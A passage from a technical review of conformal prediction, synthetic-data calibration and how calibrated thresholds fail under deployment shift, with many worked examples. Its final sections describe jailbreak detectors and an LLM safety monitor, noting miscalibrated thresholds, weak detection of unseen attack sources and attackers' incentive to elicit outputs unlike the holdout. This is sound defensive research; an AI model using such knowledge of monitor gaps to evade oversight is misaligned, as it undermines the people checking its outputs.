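4. Compute an upper confidence limit on the corrected risk that holds with probability at least 1−δ.
5. Start at the most cautious setting and relax it step by step, stopping before the limit reaches α.

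If L is the loss with human labels and L̃ the loss with machine labels, the estimate after step 3 is

mean of L̃ over N inputs − (mean of L̃ − mean of L over n inputs).

The two averages of L̃ cancel in expectation, which leaves the expected human loss however bad the machine is. In the chatbot example, suppose the judge fails 5% of 10,000 outputs. On 500 further outputs, the judge fails 25 (5%) and people fail 40 (8%). The judge's estimated bias is therefore −3 points, and subtracting it from the original 5% gives 8%.

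The cancellation requires both samples to come from the same distribution. If people label only the outputs that the judge rated doubtful, the averages no longer cancel. The human labels must also be correct, because the method uses them as ground truth.

The machine labels help more when the variance of L̃ − L is smaller, which happens when the machine and humans rarely disagree. In the example, adding the 10,000 machine labels to the 500 human labels lowers the standard deviation of the estimate from 1.21 to 1.01 points, about as much as 215 extra human labels would. With a better judge, which missed 1% of outputs and wrongly failed 0.5%, the machine labels would help as much as about 1,500 extra human labels.

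A less accurate judge can make the corrected estimate noisier than human labels alone, even with unlimited machine labels. This would happen with GPT-5.1, whose errors on the 200 audited claims give L̃ − L a variance of 0.146, compared with 0.120 for L. Giving both machine averages a weight of 0.4, fixed in advance, would keep the estimate unbiased and make its variance about 23% lower than with human labels alone.

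The method also needs a confidence limit that is tighter when the variance is small. The difference L̃ − L can range from −1 to 1, which doubles its margin in Hoeffding's inequality. At δ = 0.1, that margin would be about 12 points in the example, compared with 5 for the human labels alone. The paper develops a variance-sensitive limit specifically for 0/1 losses. Its introduction reports that coverage in image classification became less variable and less conservative, especially when the machine labels were reasonably accurate.

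Step 5 also works for losses that can rise as the output becomes more cautious, provided the order of the settings is fixed in advance. The procedure can choose a setting whose true risk exceeds α only if the first such setting in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. Testing many settings in a fixed order therefore requires no correction for their number.

A holdout labelled by machine still needs a minimum number of human labels. If people and the machine agree on all of 100 random cases, the machine could still be missing failures in up to 2.3% of cases, at 90% confidence. Ruling out a miss rate of 1% at the same confidence takes 230 random cases with no misses, so a very strict target still requires many human labels.

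### Calibration without labels

Flechsig and Pilz (2025), in *Conformal prediction without knowledge of labeled calibration data*, consider a user who receives a trained model but no labelled examples, for reasons such as data protection. They replace each missing label with the model's own prediction and run the usual procedure. For a classifier with accuracy 1−β, they prove coverage of at least 1−α−β.

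A short argument gives the same result. The holdout scores are computed for the model's first choices, so the set for a new case contains the first choice with probability at least 1−α. The first choice is wrong with probability β, so the set misses the true label with probability at most α+β.

However, a system that always returns the first choice already has coverage of 1−β, so the guarantee is weaker than what the user had without calibration. In the paper's example, a classifier uses height and weight to sort people into four classes by sex and weight category, with a 95% coverage target. Calibrating on real labels gave a probability cut-off of 0.174 and coverage of 95.1%. Calibrating on predicted labels gave a cut-off of 0.575 and coverage of 86.8%, slightly below the model's estimated accuracy of 88.7%. At most one class can have a probability above 0.575, so every set contained only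 the first choice or was empty. For one woman of normal weight, the model gave the correct class a probability of 26% and "woman with overweight" 63%. Her set included both classes under the cut-off from real labels, but only the wrong class under the cut-off from predicted labels.

The method replaces the labels with an assumption that the model's accuracy on deployed cases is known. The label-shift methods mentioned earlier assume instead that inputs within each class look the same as in a labelled holdout from elsewhere. Flechsig and Pilz acknowledge that accuracy is unknown in practice and must be estimated from labelled cases. In their example, the 1,000 cases used to estimate accuracy were the same ones that gave 95.1% coverage when used as an ordinary holdout.

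## Methods that add synthetic data and keep a guarantee

Synthetic data is safest when used before the final calibration. A user can train the model, design the score, or learn a provisional threshold with synthetic examples, and then set the final threshold on real examples that were not used in those steps. Poor synthetic data may then make the output sets larger, but it cannot reduce average coverage below the target.

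With a 95% target, this design still needs at least 19 real examples for the last step. Two newer methods can work with fewer. They let synthetic data influence the threshold itself and use the real examples to limit how far it can move, but the level they guarantee is below the target.

### An untouched real holdout

Chen and Li (2026), in *How Synthetic Labels Improve Conformal Prediction*, study what synthetic data can add when a real holdout already secures average coverage. Their user has a small number of labelled examples, many real inputs without labels, and a separate model that can label them. One version of their method works as follows:

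1. Split the labelled examples into a learning part and a final holdout of m examples.
2. Use the learning part and the machine-labelled inputs to learn a provisional threshold q(x). For each input x, it estimates the level that the true answer's score stays below with probability 1−α.
3. For each example in the final holdout, subtract q(x) from the true answer's score. Let γ be the k-th smallest difference, with k = ⌈(m+1)(1−α)⌉ as usual.
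4. For a new input, output every answer whose score is at most q(x) + γ.

Steps 3 and 4 are ordinary split conformal prediction with "score minus q(x)" as the score, so average coverage is k/(m+1) when there are no ties. If the machine labels make q(x) too high by the same amount everywhere, γ falls by that amount and the output doesn't change. Only errors that differ between inputs change the output, so the machine labels can affect which inputs get a higher threshold but not the average coverage.

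Chen and Li learn q(x) by adding the machine-labelled pool to the training loss and correcting for the labeller's bias in the same way as prediction-powered risk control does.

The method was tested on eight regression datasets with 30 random splits each. Average coverage was between 88.2% and 91.9% for every method and dataset. The table shows coverage in a poorly covered region of the inputs. This region was found on one sample, and its coverage was measured on another.

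| Dataset | One threshold for all inputs | Learned threshold, real labels | Learned threshold, real and machine labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals | 84.3% | 85.5% | 89.0% |
| Diamond prices | 62.0% | 72.4% | 81.6% |
| Gas turbine emissions | 71.9% | 80.3% | 83.9% |
| Naval propulsion | 75.2% | 76.0% | 82.5% |
| Graphics chip speed | 73.9% | 79.7% | 83.7% |
| Superconductors | 79.0% | 80.2% | 85.1% |
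| Video transcoding | 74.5% | 79.5% | 83.2% |
| Wave-energy farms | 78.1% | 80.8% | 81.3% |

The machine labels helped most on the diamond data, where a single threshold had left some diamonds with only 62% coverage. They also made the prediction sets smaller on every dataset. On the wave-energy data, which have 49 outputs per case, the gain was negligible, and another measure of uneven coverage worsened.

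Part of the gain came from having more data to stabilise the training. Chen and Li checked this by shuffling the machine-made scores among the inputs, which removes any information about individual inputs. In a simpler variant that adds the machine labels without the correction, the unshuffled labels did better than the shuffled ones on all five datasets.

The test favoured the method because the labelling model had learned from true outcomes for 16% of each dataset, while the user had only 1% for steps 1 to 3. This is realistic if someone else has trained a good model and can't share the data, but a user who holds those outcomes could use them directly. The gains also shrank as the user's own labels increased. On the diamond data, quadrupling the real labels reduced the improvement in the main measure of uneven coverage by more than 80%.

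Synthetic labels cannot reduce the random error in γ, which depends only on the final holdout. For the naval data, this holdout had about 60 examples, so at a 90% target, overall coverage varies between holdouts with a standard deviation of 3.8 points.

### Synthetic-powered predictive inference

Synthetic-powered predictive inference (SPI) is the method that Bashari and colleagues compared with the real-only and synthetic-only baselines described earlier. It uses m real scores and a larger number N of synthetic scores, in three steps:

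1. **Build the windows.** Imagine that real and synthetic scores had the same distribution. Counting arguments then give the probability of every position that the r-th smallest of m+1 real scores could take in the sorted list of synthetic scores. The window for rank r runs from position R⁻(r) to position R⁺(r), chosen to leave out a probability of at most β/2 at each end.
2. **Map the new score into its window.** Take the score of a candidate answer and find its rank r among the real scores. If the score lies inside the window for r, replace it with the closest synthetic score in the window that isn't above it. If it lies outside, replace it with the nearer end of the window.
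3. **Apply the synthetic threshold.** Include the answer if the replaced score is at or below the K-th smallest synthetic score, where K = ⌈(1−α)(N+1)⌉.

With 15 real scores, 1,000 synthetic ones and β = 0.4, the window for the highest rank, 16, runs roughly from the 905th to the 987th synthetic score. The window for rank 15 ends at about the 950th. At a 95% target, K is 951, just past the end of that window, so a candidate with rank 15 or lower always passes, however its score compares with the synthetic ones. By exchangeability, the true answer to a new case has rank 15 or lower with probability 15/16, so coverage is at least 93.75% even if the synthetic images are worthless. Pooling the same 1,015 scores would give no guarantee, because the bound on the error rate for naive pooling is above 100% here.

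The general worst-case theorem follows in the same way:

(number of ranks with R⁺(r) ≤ K) / (m+1) ≤ coverage ≤ (number of ranks with R⁻(r) ≤ K) / (m+1).

Both limits depend only on m, N, α and β, so a user can calculate them before generating any data. The theorem assumes that no synthetic scores are tied, which adding a tiny amount of random noise can ensure.

Bashari and colleagues also show that the three steps reduce to a single threshold:

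threshold = max( min(Q̃, S₍a₎), S₍b₎ ).

Here Q̃ is the (K+1)-th smallest synthetic score, and S₍r₎ is the r-th smallest real score, with S₍m+1₎ set to infinity. The numbers a and b are the highest ranks for which R⁻(r) ≤ K and R⁺(r) ≤ K. The formula uses the synthetic threshold unless it falls outside a range set by two of the real scores. For the sample sizes above, this gives:

| Target | Threshold that SPI uses | Lowest possible coverage | Highest possible coverage |
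|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Synthetic threshold, kept between the 13th smallest and the largest real score | 81.25% | 93.75% |
| 95% | The larger of the synthetic threshold and the largest real score | 93.75% | 100% |
| 98% | The larger of the synthetic threshold and the largest real score | 93.75% | 100% |

The second theorem describes coverage when the synthetic data are good. Coverage is at least 1−α−β−Δ and at most 1−α+β+Δ+1/(N+1). Here Δ is the total variation distance between the distributions of the r-th smallest of m+1 real scores and the r-th smallest of m+1 synthetic scores, averaged over all ranks r.

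At the paper's settings of β = 0.4 and a 95% target, this bound guarantees only 55% coverage for perfect synthetic data, while the worst-case theorem guarantees 93.75%. Bashari and colleagues explain that the β term reflects an extreme case where all the real scores fall outside their windows, which is unlikely when the two distributions are similar. In practice, they often observe coverage close to the target even when β is fairly large. Lowering β to 0.02 would raise this bound to 93% for perfect synthetic data, but it would also widen the windows and reduce the worst-case guarantee to 81.25%.

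Δ can also be large for a small mismatch if there are many real examples, because the score at a given rank varies little from one large sample to another. If the means of two normal distributions differ by a tenth of a standard deviation, the total variation distance is 0.04 between single scores but about 0.8 between the medians of 1,000 scores. The second theorem is therefore informative only if the match is very close or the real sample is small.

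### Results on images and medical spending

On the 30 ImageNet classes with Stable Diffusion images and a 95% target, SPI covered 95.7% of real photographs on average, ranging from 93.6% to 99.4% by class. Ten classes were below 95%, but none was below the 93.75% floor by more than the measurement error. SPI's sets averaged 4.5 labels, whereas standard calibration on the 15 real images produced sets containing all 30.

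That comparison overstates how useful the synthetic images were. Without any synthetic data, standard calibration at a 90% target already uses the largest of the 15 real scores as its threshold, which gives an average coverage of 93.75%. The next table compares this threshold with the synthetic threshold and with SPI, with the average number of labels in brackets.

| Class | Synthetic threshold alone | Largest real score alone | SPI at a 95% target |
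|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter | 95.2% (3.9) | 94.2% (5.4) | 96.8% (5.8) |
| Barracouta | 99.3% (4.5) | 95.3% (6.6) | 99.4% (6.8) |
| Siberian husky | 56.7% (2.3) | 94.1% (4.0) | 94.1% (4.2) |
| Admiral | 0.6% (3.6) | 93.6% (5.6) | 93.6% (5.8) |
| Average of all 30 classes | 86% (2.9) | 93.9% (4.3) | 95.7% (4.5) |

Nearly all of the reduction from 30 labels to about 4 came from accepting 93.75% coverage instead of 95%. The generated images could only raise the threshold further, which made coverage vary less between trials in the classes where the images resembled real photographs. For lighters, the standard deviation of coverage fell from about 6 points with the largest real score as the threshold to about 2 points with SPI. For huskies and admirals, it stayed at about 6 points because the largest real score nearly always determined the threshold.

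At the 90% target, the synthetic images had more influence and did more harm. Coverage averaged 87% over the 30 classes and was below 90% in 23 of them. It was 80.4% for huskies and 81.3% for admirals, both close to the 81.25% floor. These figures are far above the 44% and 0.2% from the synthetic threshold alone, but they still mean error rates of nearly 20% for a user who asked for 10%.

The worst-case floor holds even if the synthetic scores depend on the real ones, because the real scores alone set the limits. A user can therefore rescale the synthetic scores to fit the real scores, or select the synthetic examples most similar to the real examples, without setting aside real data for either step. The number of selected examples must be fixed in advance.

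Bashari and colleagues tried this without a generator. They used 1,500 labelled photographs from 100 other ImageNet classes as substitute data, and for each class of interest they selected the 20 classes with the most similar scores. At a 98% target, selection reduced the average prediction set for golden retrievers from 7.9 to 6.5 labels, while coverage fell from 99.6% to 98.0%. For jays, the average set shrank from 11.4 to 8.7 labels with almost no change in coverage. Selection didn't help when all 30 classes shared a single threshold, because a few substitute classes can't represent such a varied population.

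In the healthcare spending experiment, with 15 current respondents per age group and a 90% target, SPI's coverage was close to 90% and varied less than coverage using the current respondents alone. The older survey panel also gave good coverage by itself, so the benefit of SPI here was the guarantee that coverage would have been at least 81.25% even if the panel had been misleading.

SPI can only improve the average, because it applies one threshold to all inputs unless the user defines groups. On all eight datasets in Chen and Li's tests, coverage in the badly covered regions was slightly lower with SPI than with plain split conformal prediction. For diamonds, coverage in the worst region was 60.4% with SPI and 62.0% with split conformal prediction.

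### General synthetic-powered inference

Bashari, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *General Synthetic-Powered Inference*, propose a simpler rule that also works for risk control and hypothesis tests. The method, GESPI, runs an existing procedure three times:

- on the real data at the chosen error rate α, which gives the set C(real, α)
- on the real data at a slightly higher error rate α + ε, which gives C(real, α+ε)
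- on the real and synthetic data together at α, which gives C(pooled, α)

The output is

C(real, α) ∩ ( C(pooled, α) ∪ C(real, α+ε) ).

The guarantee holds because the sets are nested. A higher tolerated error rate gives a smaller set, so C(real, α+ε) lies inside C(real, α). The output therefore always contains C(real, α+ε), which misses the true answer with probability at most α + ε, so the same bound applies to the output. The output also always lies inside C(real, α), so it can't be larger than the set from the real data alone.

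For split conformal prediction, this means keeping the pooled threshold between the two thresholds from the real data. With 99 real examples, a 95% target and ε = 2%, these are the 93rd and 95th smallest real scores. SPI with 1,000 synthetic examples and β = 0.4 gives a similar range, from the 93rd to the 97th.

A variant of GESPI leaves out the first set, so the output can be larger than C(real, α). For this variant, Bashari and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at most

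α + min(ε, c·d),

where c is the largest possible loss. The distance d is the total variation distance between two distributions of the pooled procedure's loss. One is the actual distribution, and the other is the distribution that the loss would have if the real examples and the new case also came from the synthetic distribution. Good synthetic data therefore keep the risk near α, and bad data raise it by at most ε.

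The upper limit in the main version prevents synthetic data from raising a threshold that is too low, a drawback that the paper's emphasis on set size tends to hide. With 99 real examples and a 95% target, about 44% of holdouts give such a threshold by chance, and even perfect synthetic data couldn't correct it. In another 23% of holdouts, even the 93rd smallest score is too high, and the lower limit prevents a full correction. Perfect synthetic data would therefore determine the threshold in only about a third of holdouts. The variant without the upper limit can correct thresholds that are too low, but it sometimes gives larger sets than the real data alone.

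### Experiments with GESPI

Bashari and colleagues repeated the ImageNet experiment with FLUX.1 images, a 95% target and ε = 2%. With 15 real images per class, C(real, α) contains every label, and the threshold for C(real, α+ε) is the largest real score. GESPI therefore uses the larger of this score and the pooled threshold. This rule is almost the same as SPI's, and the two methods performed similarly. For magpies, using the largest real score alone gave coverage as low as 60% in some trials, while GESPI stayed near 95% with much less variation. SPI did worse than GESPI when there were few synthetic images, because GESPI's pooled threshold uses the real scores as well as the synthetic ones.

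The main test of risk control used AlphaFold2, a program that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. AlphaFold2 gives a position and a confidence for every amino acid, and the system withholds low-confidence positions. The loss is the share of all positions in the protein that the system releases with an error of more than 3 ångströms (0.3 nanometres).

The real holdout had ten proteins with known structures. For the synthetic data, Bashari and colleagues used up to 1,000 related proteins from AlphaFold2's database search. Nobody had measured the structures of these proteins, so AlphaFold2's own error estimates replaced the true errors. The synthetic holdout would be unsafe by itself because the model under test labelled it.

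With ε = 5%, average risk over ten random splits was close to the target, and GESPI withheld less than calibration on the ten real proteins alone. The paper describes two proteins in detail:

| Protein | Withheld, real data only | Withheld, GESPI | Loss, real data only | Loss, GESPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1029 | 100% | 85.6% | 0% | about 7% |
| T1078 | about 91% | about 48% | 0% | 0% |

For T1029, the target was 5% and the guaranteed limit was 10%. Both apply to the average over proteins, so a 7% loss on one protein doesn't violate either. However, the smaller amount withheld came with more errors.

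The guarantee in this experiment also assumes that the loss for any protein is at most 0.5. Conformal risk control needs a value for B, the largest possible loss, and Bashari and colleagues chose 0.5 because AlphaFold2 is usually accurate, although a protein could in principle have errors at every position. With B = 1, ten proteins would be too few for a 5% target, so the real-only method would have to withhold everything. Even the 10% target would require a much more cautious threshold.

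Another experiment used real data of doubtful quality instead of generated data. The task was to flag outliers in batches of records, such as fraudulent credit card payments, while limiting the chance of any false alarm in a batch to 15%. The holdout had 100 records known to be normal. Another 2,500 records were unchecked and contained 5% outliers, so Bashari and colleagues removed the 2.5% that looked most suspicious and treated the rest as synthetic data. With ε = 10%, GESPI's false alarm rate was near 15% on three datasets. On one of them, GESPI also found more outliers than the real-only method at the same false alarm rate.

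### The price of worst-case protection

Both methods guarantee less than the target level unless the user adjusts the settings. Bashari and colleagues describe ε as an "admission cost", the additional risk a user accepts for a chance to benefit from synthetic data. They suggest choosing it in proportion to α, for instance 0.2α or 0.5α, which gives guaranteed coverage of 94% or 92.5% when the target is 95%.

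SPI users can raise the floor by changing α or β, and an algorithm in the paper finds the smallest β for a desired floor. But with 15 real examples, the floor can only be a multiple of 1/16. A floor above 95% must therefore be 100%, and the system then outputs every possible answer.

More real examples don't remove this trade-off. SPI guarantees coverage of at least j/(m+1) because its threshold is never below the j-th smallest real score. Guaranteeing the full nominal level this way would require a threshold at least as high as the one from standard calibration on the real data, so synthetic data could make the sets larger but never smaller. Bashari and colleagues also present the higher limit α + ε as necessary for synthetic data to bring any benefit.

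A fair comparison for GESPI is therefore calibration on the real data alone at the lower guaranteed level, which gives sets at least as small as GESPI's and the same worst-case guarantee. Synthetic data can still give a threshold that is closer to the original target and varies less from one calibration sample to another. This is useful because a deployed system uses only one threshold, but the gain is smaller than the comparison with sets containing all 30 labels suggests.

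The gain shrinks as the synthetic data get worse, because the limits from the real data set the threshold more often. Coverage then again depends more on which real examples happen to be in the holdout. If the generated images are useless and the threshold is the largest of 15 real scores, coverage averages 93.75% but falls below 85% in about 9% of holdouts.

Bashari and colleagues suggest testing whether the losses on real and synthetic data differ, and using only the real data if they do. Such a test is weak when real examples are few, which is when the methods are most useful. Suppose the synthetic threshold is meant to cover 95% of real cases but covers only 86%, the average in the ImageNet experiment. A test that rejects the synthetic data when at least three of 15 real examples exceed the threshold will detect this about 35% of the time. It will also wrongly reject a threshold that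 does cover 95% about 4% of the time.

Both guarantees assume that the real examples are exchangeable with the cases in deployment. The first paper lists this as a limitation, because its guarantee allows for any difference between the synthetic and real data but not for differences between the real holdout and later cases. If deployed scores are higher by half a standard deviation, as in the earlier normal example, the floor of 93.75% from 15 real examples falls to about 86%. Fifteen photographs from the wrong hospital or season would set the wrong limits on the threshold, and the synthetic data could then move it anywhere between those limits.

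## What happened when calibrated systems met new data

A holdout of real, correctly labelled examples can still give the wrong threshold if the examples don't come from the cases the deployed system handles. Developers often have to use a holdout from another institution, an earlier version of the product or a public benchmark. Several studies from 2026 measured what happens to thresholds set on such data.

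### Kidney patients in a second hospital

Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, trained five standard classifiers to detect chronic kidney disease from 24 clinical and laboratory measurements. The data came from 400 patients of a hospital in Vellore, India, with 279 for training, 60 for the holdout and 61 for testing. With a 90% target, coverage was between 80% and 98% on the test patients. It was between 21% and 25% on 97 patients from a hospital in Boston, taken from the public demonstration version of MIMIC-IV. Coverage fell by 57 to 76 percentage points, depending on the classifier.

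The 80% figure in Vellore came from logistic regression. Eniolade attributes it to the model's poorly calibrated probabilities, but the conformal guarantee doesn't require well-calibrated probabilities. With so few holdout and test patients, chance alone produces a result this low about 6% of the time.

Chance can't explain the Boston results. In Vellore 62.5% of the patients had the disease, compared with 23.7% in Boston. The Boston records lacked seven of the 24 measurements, so Eniolade filled them in with typical values from Vellore. Eniolade also derived the diagnoses of the Boston patients from a formula that uses blood creatinine, which was a different basis from the one used in Vellore. On the Boston data, the classifiers ranked ill patients above healthy ones only about half the time.

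Logistic regression gave every Boston patient exactly one label and was right for 23.7% of them, the same as the share who had the disease. A model that labeled every patient as ill would produce the same figures. Eniolade describes the comparison as a stress test rather than a formal external validation, which seems right. It shows how far coverage can fall when almost everything changes at once, but it doesn't measure the usual drop between hospitals.

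The XGBoost classifier returned an empty set for 53% of the Boston patients, far above the 10% limit, so its outputs alone would have revealed the problem. The outputs from logistic regression showed no such sign.

### Organs in CT scans

*Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control for Multi-Organ CT Segmentation* (Adhikary, Chabi and Mastmeyer, 2026) describes a more typical change of hospital. Its neural network outlines 12 organs in abdominal scans. The network estimates the probability that each voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) belongs to each organ, and an organ's outline contains all voxels whose probability is above that organ's threshold. A lower threshold misses less of the organ but includes more of the surrounding tissue. The loss is the share of the organ's voxels that the outline misses. For each organ separately, the method aims to keep the average loss at or below 10%, with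 90% confidence.

The holdout was 236 scans from AMOS, a public collection. When Adhikary and colleagues calibrated and tested within AMOS, each organ's loss stayed within the limit in at least 95% of random splits. They then applied the AMOS thresholds to 163 scans of cancer patients from another collection, RAOS, and the average loss exceeded 10% for 7 of the 12 organs. The table shows some of these organs.

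| Organ | Threshold | Missed in AMOS | Missed in RAOS (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duodenum | 0.024 | 6.3% | 29.7% (26.4–33.0%) |
| Gallbladder | 0.051 | 6.3% | 16.1% (13.1–19.6%) |
| Right kidney | 0.741 | 6.4% | 14.3% (13.0–15.9%) |
| Spleen | 0.861 | 6.4% | 10.5% (9.8–11.2%) |
| Liver | 0.892 | 6.3% | 8.5% (8.0–8.9%) |
| Each adrenal gland | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The spleen's interval includes 10%, so only the other six of the seven failures are clear. The adrenal glands passed only because their threshold was zero, which makes the outline cover the entire scan. For all ten organs with a meaningful threshold, the network missed more in RAOS than in AMOS. Three of them still stayed under the limit because the AMOS thresholds had left a margin of about 4 points.

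Many RAOS patients had had all or part of an organ surgically removed, but this doesn't seem to explain the result. The average loss was 11.1% in patients without such surgery, 11.1% after partial removal and 12.2% after full removal. The data don't include details of the scanners or imaging protocols, so the cause is unknown.

Thresholds calibrated on a smaller holdout appeared to transfer better because they were more cautious. With 59 AMOS scans for calibration, typically only two organs exceeded the limit in RAOS. A small holdout requires a wider safety margin and therefore lower thresholds. The liver's threshold, for example, fell from 0.892 to 0.614.

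### Good averages and failing groups

In *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, Sharma and Dutta (2026) studied the image classifier CLIP and two similar models, OpenCLIP and SigLIP. They set thresholds for 90% coverage on 25,000 ImageNet photographs, then tested them on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of the same 1,000 classes. Average coverage was about 86% for all three models, a shortfall many users might accept.

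Coverage was below 70% in 10–12% of the classes and zero in the worst ones. Each class had about 50 drawings, enough that practically no class would show coverage below 70% by chance if true coverage were 90% in every class.

The average stays high because the prediction sets contain the right label for 97–99% of the drawings that the model classifies correctly. When the model's first choice is wrong, the sets contain the right label only 65–75% of the time. Classes that the model rarely recognises in drawings therefore have very low coverage.

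The photographs don't show which classes will have low coverage in drawings. With CLIP, a class's coverage in drawings had a rank correlation of 0.70 with accuracy on drawings of that class, but only 0.14 with accuracy on photographs of it. Setting a separate threshold for each class on photographs barely changed the share of classes with coverage below 70%. About 55% of the classes needed a higher threshold for drawings than for photographs, and the two thresholds were nearly uncorrelated across classes.

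A stricter target and larger models didn't solve the problem either. With a 99.9% target, CLIP's average prediction set contained 453 of the 1,000 labels, but its worst class still had only 31% coverage. The strongest of the larger models classified 73% of the drawings correctly, but 11% of its classes had coverage below 70%.

The same pattern can appear in medical images, even with far fewer classes. Akhtar (2026), in *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift*, moved models from one collection of skin images to another. Among the cases the system accepted, coverage of the worst disease class averaged 92.6% with one recent conformal method and 86.4% with another, compared with a benchmark of 95%.

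Groups also matter when their proportions change. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) had small language models answer multiple-choice science questions and decline those for which their uncertainty was above a threshold. The threshold was meant to keep the error rate among answered questions at or below 10%, with 95% confidence. The holdout had equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, but half of the test questions were hard.

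For Qwen3-4B, the change raised the average error rate from 7.0% to 9.9%, and the share of trials with an error rate above 10% rose from 11% to 47%. No trial exceeded 10% when each level of difficulty had its own threshold. Salem and colleagues had defined difficulty by the model's own uncertainty, the same number that the threshold acts on, which might have exaggerated the effect. When they used another model to define difficulty, the error rate with a single threshold still exceeded 10% in 31% of trials.

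### Prompts from a collection and prompts from users

Many companies screen prompts for attempts to bypass a language model's safety training. A detector with too many false alarms blocks ordinary users, so a natural way to set its threshold is to choose the cut-off that flags 5% of a set of harmless prompts. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, did this with 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They tested five detectors, each on four language models.

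On harmless prompts from real users in the ToxicChat dataset, the MTK detector had false-alarm rates between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model. Of the 20 combinations of detector and language model, 19 had rates above 5%. With a holdout of only 200, chance can account for rates up to about 9%, but 16 combinations exceeded that. On WildChat, a second collection of user prompts, 19 of the 20 combinations again exceeded 5%.

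When Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts, its false-alarm rate on other ToxicChat prompts was between 3.2% and 5.4%. Thresholds set on ToxicChat subsets as small as the Dolly holdout also gave fewer false alarms than the Dolly threshold, so the larger holdout was not the reason for the lower rate.

The curated prompts had lower risk scores than the users' prompts, so the threshold set on them was too low. For MTK and one other detector, some of the harmless examples used to compute the scores also came from Dolly. The researchers removed exact duplicates from the holdout, but these two detectors may still give other Dolly prompts unusually low scores.

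The low threshold had also made the detectors look more effective. With Llama-2, MTK caught an average of 96.5% of attacks across 12 types at the Dolly threshold, but only 57.0% at the threshold set on user prompts. Someone who tested the detector only on curated prompts would have expected 5% false alarms and 96.5% detection, but no single threshold achieved both on real traffic.

### A new prompt template or a new model

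The system can change while the users and their questions stay the same. Salem and colleagues set a threshold for Qwen3-4B with a standard prompt template, then switched to two other templates. The error limit was again 10% of answered questions.

| Template | Errors, old threshold | Questions answered, old threshold | Errors, new threshold | Questions answered, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
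| Standard | 7.3% | 86.9% | – | – |
| Formal wording | 7.8% | 90.0% | 7.8% | 90.0% |
| Explicit reasoning steps | 20.3% | 67.4% | 6.7% | 36.0% |

The formal wording made almost no difference, while the instruction to reason in steps raised the error rate to twice the permitted level. Recalibration brought the error rate back within the limit, but the system then declined to answer nearly two thirds of the questions.

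Salem and colleagues explain that the reasoning template made the model less certain, even about its correct answers. This can account for the drop in answered questions, but not for the increase in errors. If uncertainty had risen for every question, the old threshold would have rejected more answers, including wrong ones. Errors increased because the model was now confident about many wrong answers, which made its confidence a less reliable sign of correctness. A threshold can only compensate for that by rejecting more answers.

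A new model version can have a similar effect. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) describes a method that asks a system the same question several times and takes its most frequent answer. The method then uses human checks to calculate a reliability level, a lower limit on how often that answer is right. On school mathematics problems, the level was 94.6% for GPT-4.1 and 89.8% for the smaller GPT-4.1-nano. A company that switched to the smaller model would have to raise its stated error limit from 5.4% to 10.2%.

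Mouzouni recommends 50 to 100 human checks. With 50 checks, an estimate of a level near 95% has a standard deviation of about 3 points, so a quick check after an update could easily miss a difference of this size.

### Which cases a safety monitor's promise covers

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks a language model's output as the model generates it. At each step a second model, the verifier, estimates the probability that the output is safe. The monitor raises an alarm as soon as the estimate falls below a threshold, which comes from either conformal risk control or its high-probability counterpart. The guarantee limits the share of safe outputs that cause an alarm.

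The method assumes that the labelled holdout is exchangeable with the deployment data. Its guarantee on the false-alarm rate therefore covers the safe outputs that this language model gives its actual users, as scored by this verifier. A new user group, model version or verifier changes the distribution of those scored outputs. An increase in harmful requests doesn't affect it as long as the safe outputs stay the same, because the false-alarm rate counts only safe outputs.

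Schirmer and colleagues tested the monitor on mathematical solutions and on conversations with harmful requests, one dataset at a time, and false alarms stayed within the limit. The share of unsafe outputs it caught, for which the false-alarm guarantee sets no minimum, varied much more. It was close to 100% on a dataset the verifier had been specially trained for, and below 80% on conversations where a general-purpose verifier supplied the estimates.

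The same method can instead limit the share of unsafe outputs that the monitor misses. The holdout must then contain unsafe outputs that resemble future ones, but attackers have a strong incentive to elicit outputs unlike those in the holdout.

Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, examined what a threshold based on known attacks can do about new ones. Their system receives a stream of attack prompts and should raise an alarm when they come from an unfamiliar source, meaning an attack method outside the known collection. One detector, Persist-3, works in roughly these steps:

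1. For each new prompt, compute a conformal p-value against every known source. A low value means that the prompt would be unusual for that source.
2. Average the evidence against each source over the last ten prompts.
3. Take the source with the least evidence against it, which is the best available explanation of the recent prompts.
4. Raise an alarm if even this source fits badly three times in a row.

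Qian and colleagues chose the alarm threshold using only known sources. They proved a limit on false alarms when the recent prompts all come from one known source. For unseen sources, the chance of an alarm depends on how much they differ from the known ones, which nobody can know beforehand. Persist-3 detected 45.8% of the unseen sources, and a detector that accumulates evidence over the whole stream detected 64.8%.

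### How many local examples recalibration needs

Recalibrating on labelled cases from deployment restores the guarantee. The number of cases needed depends on the type of guarantee, how many groups need their own threshold, and how useful the output has to be.

| System and limit | Labelled cases from the new setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Organ outlines, 10% average loss with 90% confidence | 25 | Usable thresholds for 6 of 12 organs |
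| Same six organs, 10% loss on average over holdouts | 10–15 | Usable thresholds, weaker guarantee |
| Science questions, 10% errors with 95% confidence | 25 | No questions answered |
| Same | 50 | 28% answered |
| Same | 100 | 56% answered |
| Same | 500 | 70% answered |
| False alarms of MTK, 5% | about 1,000 | 3.2–5.4% false alarms |
| Drawings, 90% coverage in each of 1,000 classes | 15 per class, or 15,000 | 53% coverage in the worst class |

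For the organs, Adhikary and colleagues count a threshold as usable if it keeps the loss within the limit and at least half of the outlined voxels belong to the organ. They chose the second criterion for illustration and did not validate it clinically. The six organs are the liver, spleen, stomach, bladder and both kidneys. The pancreas needed about 40 local scans and the oesophagus about 80, while the other four organs had no usable threshold with up to 100 scans.

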